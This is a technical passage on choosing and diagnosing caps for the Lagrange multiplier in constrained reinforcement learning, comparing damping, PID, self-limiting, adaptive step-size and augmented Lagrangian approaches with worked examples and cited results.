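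One more training run, with λ fixed at half the proposed cap, can test whether the cap is high enough. If the agent's cost ends up under the limit, the dual function is already rising at that λ, so λ* is at most half the cap. This test needs neither a slack estimate nor a unit conversion. But an agent that stalled in some harmless behaviour would also pass, so the agent's return should be well above that of the cost-only policy.

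### Checks for an existing run

For a run that has already finished, the training log should show how often λ was at its cap in, say, the last third of training, and what the agent's cost was during those updates. It also helps to record how much the clamp discards. If S is the total discarded over K plain gradient updates, then

average excess ≤ (λ_K − λ_0 + S)/(ηK).

This restores the inequality that a clamp otherwise breaks. In the infeasible example with a cap of 4, S is 98.4 after 1,000 updates, and the right-hand side is again 1.024, the true average excess.

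| Check | Result | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates at the cap | Almost none | The cap isn't causing the violation |
| Updates at the cap | Some, with average cost near the limit | The cap is trimming the peaks of an oscillating multiplier |
| Updates at the cap | Nearly all, with cost over the limit | The multiplier is saturated |
| Updates at the cap | Nearly all, with cost under the limit | The multiplier is responding late, for example because of Adam's running average |
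| Doubling the cap | Cost falls to the limit and λ settles below the new cap | The old cap was too low |
| Doubling the cap | Cost falls but λ stays at the new cap | The new cap is also too low, or the limit is out of reach |
| Doubling the cap | Cost stays the same and λ stays at the new cap | Inconclusive |
| Doubling the cap | Cost rises | The larger multiplier is probably destabilising the policy |
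| Changing the limit | Cost follows the limit | The multiplier is working |
| Changing the limit | Cost stays the same, above both limits | The multiplier is saturated |

Doubling the cap once may not reveal that the cap is the problem. In the original three-action example with d = 1, raising the cap from 1.2 to 2.4 leaves the agent on the moderate action, because the frontier's slope there is 3. The cost comes down to the limit only after a second doubling, to 4.8. Both versions also need several seeds, since the difference between two single runs may be noise.

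Loosening the cost limit gives more information than tightening it, because the limit at which λ falls below its cap is the lowest cost that the cap can enforce.

### Low cap, infeasible limit or stalled policy

If cost stays over the limit after several doublings, either the limit is infeasible or the policy has stopped improving. The cost-only policy helps to distinguish these cases. If it also exceeds the limit, this network and training method probably can't meet the limit, although a larger network or better exploration might. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tightened the limits for a simulated four-legged robot, in one case allowing torque violations in only one of every 100,000 samples. Some runs then broke their limits, which they attribute to the smaller set of feasible policies. Training a cost-only policy would test that explanation.

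If the cost-only policy meets the limit, the designer can compare it with the policy from the saturated run. The two have equal Lagrangian values at the multiplier

(J_R(run) − J_R(safe)) / (J_C(run) − J_C(safe)).

In the three-action example at d = 1, a run stuck on the moderate action gives 6/2 = 3. With an effective cap below 3, the moderate action scores higher than the safe one, so the agent is correctly maximising its objective and the cap is too low. With a cap of 4, the safe action scores 4 and the moderate one 2. If the agent still takes the moderate action, it has stopped improving, and raising the cap may not help. This comparison needs enough episodes to estimate the returns and costs of both policies, but no further training.

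A poorly chosen policy learning rate can keep an agent's cost above its limit. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car with the multiplier fixed at 1. The agent stayed over its cost limit of 10 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and did better with 0.0006. When they fixed the multiplier at 5, the lower learning rate worked better. So a cost above the limit doesn't prove that the multiplier is too small.

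### The case for a low cap

A cap derived from slack may be too high to prevent much overshoot. With a slack of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, λ takes 550 updates to fall from the cap of 58 in the table to λ* = 3, compared with 10 from a cap of 4.

A low cap also makes policy updates steadier, because a single learning rate has to suit a narrower range of multipliers. In the FOCOPS paper's tests, some robots earned more reward with a low cap without incurring more constraint cost. A designer who doesn't know λ* may therefore prefer a cap that has worked on similar tasks to a derived one ten times larger.

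A cap may prevent the agent from meeting the cost limit. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared multipliers on the simulated Ant and found that FOCOPS's cap stopped the oscillations after about 200 of 500 epochs, but judged that it made the constraint harder to satisfy. Their main results don't show a lasting violation, though, since FOCOPS averaged a cost of 100.0 on Ant against a limit of 103.12.

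Damping the dual update can reduce overshoot without changing the problem that the agent solves. PPO-EAL has an optional damped update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d) + k(J_C − J_C,old)),

where J_C,old is the previous cost and k is a constant. When cost is falling, the last term lowers λ before the agent reaches the limit. Once cost is steady, the term is zero, so λ can settle only if the cost meets the limit, or if λ is zero and the cost is under it. A clamped multiplier can also settle with the cost over the limit. Added up over many updates, the changes in cost amount to k times the difference between the current and the initial cost, as long as λ stays positive. The damping therefore works much like the proportional term in the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed.

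The evidence for damping is mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a controller that includes the plain and PID updates as special cases. Their largest reported improvements were 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-controlled and plain Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, the two earned the same average return. The PID version had a lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th-percentile cost, 83 against 64.

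Damping also adds constants to tune. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes PPO-Lagrangian's oscillations to the difficulty of choosing an initial multiplier and learning rate, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that PID gains can be too high or too low. Poor gains can make the multiplier respond slowly or become unstable, but unlike a low cap, they don't make a policy that violates the constraint optimal. So it seems better to control overshoot with damping and use a high cap as a safeguard against runaway growth.

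### Multipliers that limit themselves

In some online learning problems, the multiplier stays bounded without a preset cap or knowledge of the slack. Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024), in *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*, prove this for a bidder in repeated advertising auctions. In each of T rounds, the bidder chooses a bid, receives a reward and incurs a cost, both between 0 and 1. Total cost must stay within a budget and, under the return-on-investment constraint, must not exceed total reward. The slack α is the margin by which some policy satisfies both constraints in every round, or on average if the rounds are random draws.

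The bidder can always bid nothing, so the slack of the budget constraint is known and the algorithm caps its multiplier in the ordinary way. The slack of the return-on-investment constraint is unknown, and the algorithm sets no upper limit on its multiplier, λ below.

The proof relies on regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. An ordinary no-regret learner keeps its regret small relative to T over the whole run, while a weakly adaptive learner does so over every stretch of consecutive rounds. If the policy and the multipliers both come from weakly adaptive learners, λ stays at or below 2/α with high probability. Plain gradient steps meet this requirement for the multipliers.

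The proof is by contradiction. Suppose λ climbs from 1/α to 2/α over n rounds without dropping below 1/α. The learner's total Lagrangian payoff in those rounds, reward minus penalties, then has two bounds:

- A safe policy satisfies the constraint by α, so it gains at least α × 1/α = 1 per round, or n in total. The learner's payoff must be at least n minus its regret over this stretch.
- Raising λ by 1/α with a step size of η takes a total violation of 1/(αη). At a price of at least 1/α per unit, the penalties come to about 1/(α²η), up to the regret of the dual learner. Rewards add at most n, so the payoff is at most about n − 1/(α²η).

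Both can be true only if the regrets add up to at least 1/(α²η). But the policy learner's regret is at most about √T/α², because its bound grows with the square of the largest loss, and the losses scale as 1/α. The factor α² cancels, so a step size sufficiently below 1/√T gives a contradiction for any slack α. λ therefore cannot exceed 2/α, which is twice the crude bound for rewards between 0 and 1. Proofs often impose the same limit by projecting λ onto [0, 2/α].

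Because no clamp discards any steps, a bounded multiplier also limits the total violation to at most 1 + 2/(ηα). With the required step size, this bound grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

Ordinary no-regret learners don't give this guarantee, even with a correctly derived cap. Castiglioni and colleagues show this with an auction whose slack is 1/16. The bidder does well through two long phases, then overbids in the last T/52 rounds. λ jumps to its cap of 16, but the bidder doesn't respond. Its regret over the whole run is zero or less because the earlier gains offset the later losses, yet its total violation is T/208. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) describes the same failure for a broader class of constraints.

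Weak adaptivity prevents this by forcing the policy to respond within each stretch of rounds. A fixed-share update can achieve this by spreading a small part of the probability weight across all actions after each step, so that no action becomes too unlikely to recover. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) extends the self-limiting multiplier to CMDPs, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) does the same for a policy-optimisation method with fixed share.

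The result doesn't apply directly to deep networks, because PPO has no comparable regret bound for a neural policy. A network that now almost never takes safe actions may respond to a rising multiplier as slowly as the bidder in the counterexample. Adding some uniform randomness to its actions would keep safe actions possible but wouldn't guarantee that the network learns to prefer them in time.

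The proof's step size is another obstacle, because it is so small that λ can't exceed √T/16 after T rounds, whatever the agent does. With the 500 dual updates of a typical robot benchmark, that limit is only 1.4. The contradiction argument applies only when α is above 10/√T, so a slack of α = 0.1 requires more than 10,000 updates. In a shorter run, λ stays below 2/α because it hasn't had time to grow, and it may not have reached λ* either.

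### Adapting the policy's step size

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues lower the policy's learning rate as the multiplier λ grows, instead of capping λ. The gradient of the Lagrangian can change at a rate of up to L(λ) = L_R + λL_C, where L_R and L_C are the corresponding limits for the gradients of return and cost. They derive one learning rate proportional to 1/L(λ) and another proportional to 1/L(λ)². If L_R and L_C are equal, raising λ from 1 to 5 divides the first learning rate by 3 and the second by 9.

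This method matched or outperformed constant learning rates and made training steadier on four simulated tasks, with PPO-Lagrangian and a second Lagrangian method. Its derivation assumes the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the network's parameters, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning, though it may hold near a local optimum. The method addresses the instability caused by large multipliers, which is one reason for capping them, but λ can still overshoot.

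### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term, as ALaM does in each state. In APPO, the method of Dai and colleagues, the resulting weight on cost is

max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)),

where σ is the penalty factor. It is also the step size of the dual update, and APPO increases it when the violation is larger than about 1/σ. The dual step is therefore adaptive.

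Near the optimum, the violation is approximately (λ* − λ)/σ, including when λ is capped too low. In the three-action example at d = 1, a cap of 2 leaves the agent 1 over the limit without the squared penalty. With the penalty and σ = 10, the excess is (3 − 2)/10 = 0.1, because the penalty adds the weight that the capped multiplier can't. The multiplier would remove the remaining excess if it could rise to 3.

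Among methods that stayed within the cost limit, APPO had or shared the highest return on seven of eight simulated tasks. On the eighth, it was just behind a PID-controlled method. Some of these leads are small compared with the noise. On a car task with buttons, for example, APPO's return was 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.4, compared with 1.8 for a plain Lagrangian method. In a test more relevant to caps, Dai and colleagues tuned several methods at a cost limit of 50 and reran them at 25 without retuning. APPO adapted to the new limit, while the methods that relied on penalties alone appeared to need retuning.

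Penalty-only methods still depend on a constant chosen in advance. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hinge penalty whose slope must be at least the largest optimal multiplier, so choosing the slope poses the same problem as choosing a cap. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts penalising cost before the agent reaches the limit. The weight on cost rises as slack shrinks but never exceeds a preset constant τ, which therefore acts as a cap.

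PPO-EAL combines a multiplier with a squared penalty of fixed weight β that applies only above the limit. Under its theorem, the augmented and original problems have matching local solutions if β is large enough and the multiplier is close to λ*. The convergence proof keeps the multiplier in a bounded set, although the algorithm has no cap. The proof also assumes that training can settle only at policies that meet the limits, which rules out saturation.

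In their experiments, Ding, Gao and colleagues set β equal to the multiplier's learning rate, which they describe as a mild regulariser that gives only approximate exactness. On the four-legged robot, a β 20 times larger still satisfied every constraint, but higher values violated some. They suggest that a very large penalty amplifies noise in the policy updates. A large β can therefore cause the same instability that capping λ is meant to avoid.

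The damped version of PPO-EAL met all the limits in four simulated tasks, while APPO broke limits on two of them. In a test with five seeds, the damped version also kept the robot's torque within its limit more reliably than the undamped version. It earned at least as much reward as unconstrained PPO on all four tasks, and on a robot-arm task it earned 33.7 against 18.5. Meeting the limits apparently did not reduce reward, which suggests that λ* was small. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where safety requires giving up a lot of reward, which is where a low cap would do the most harm.
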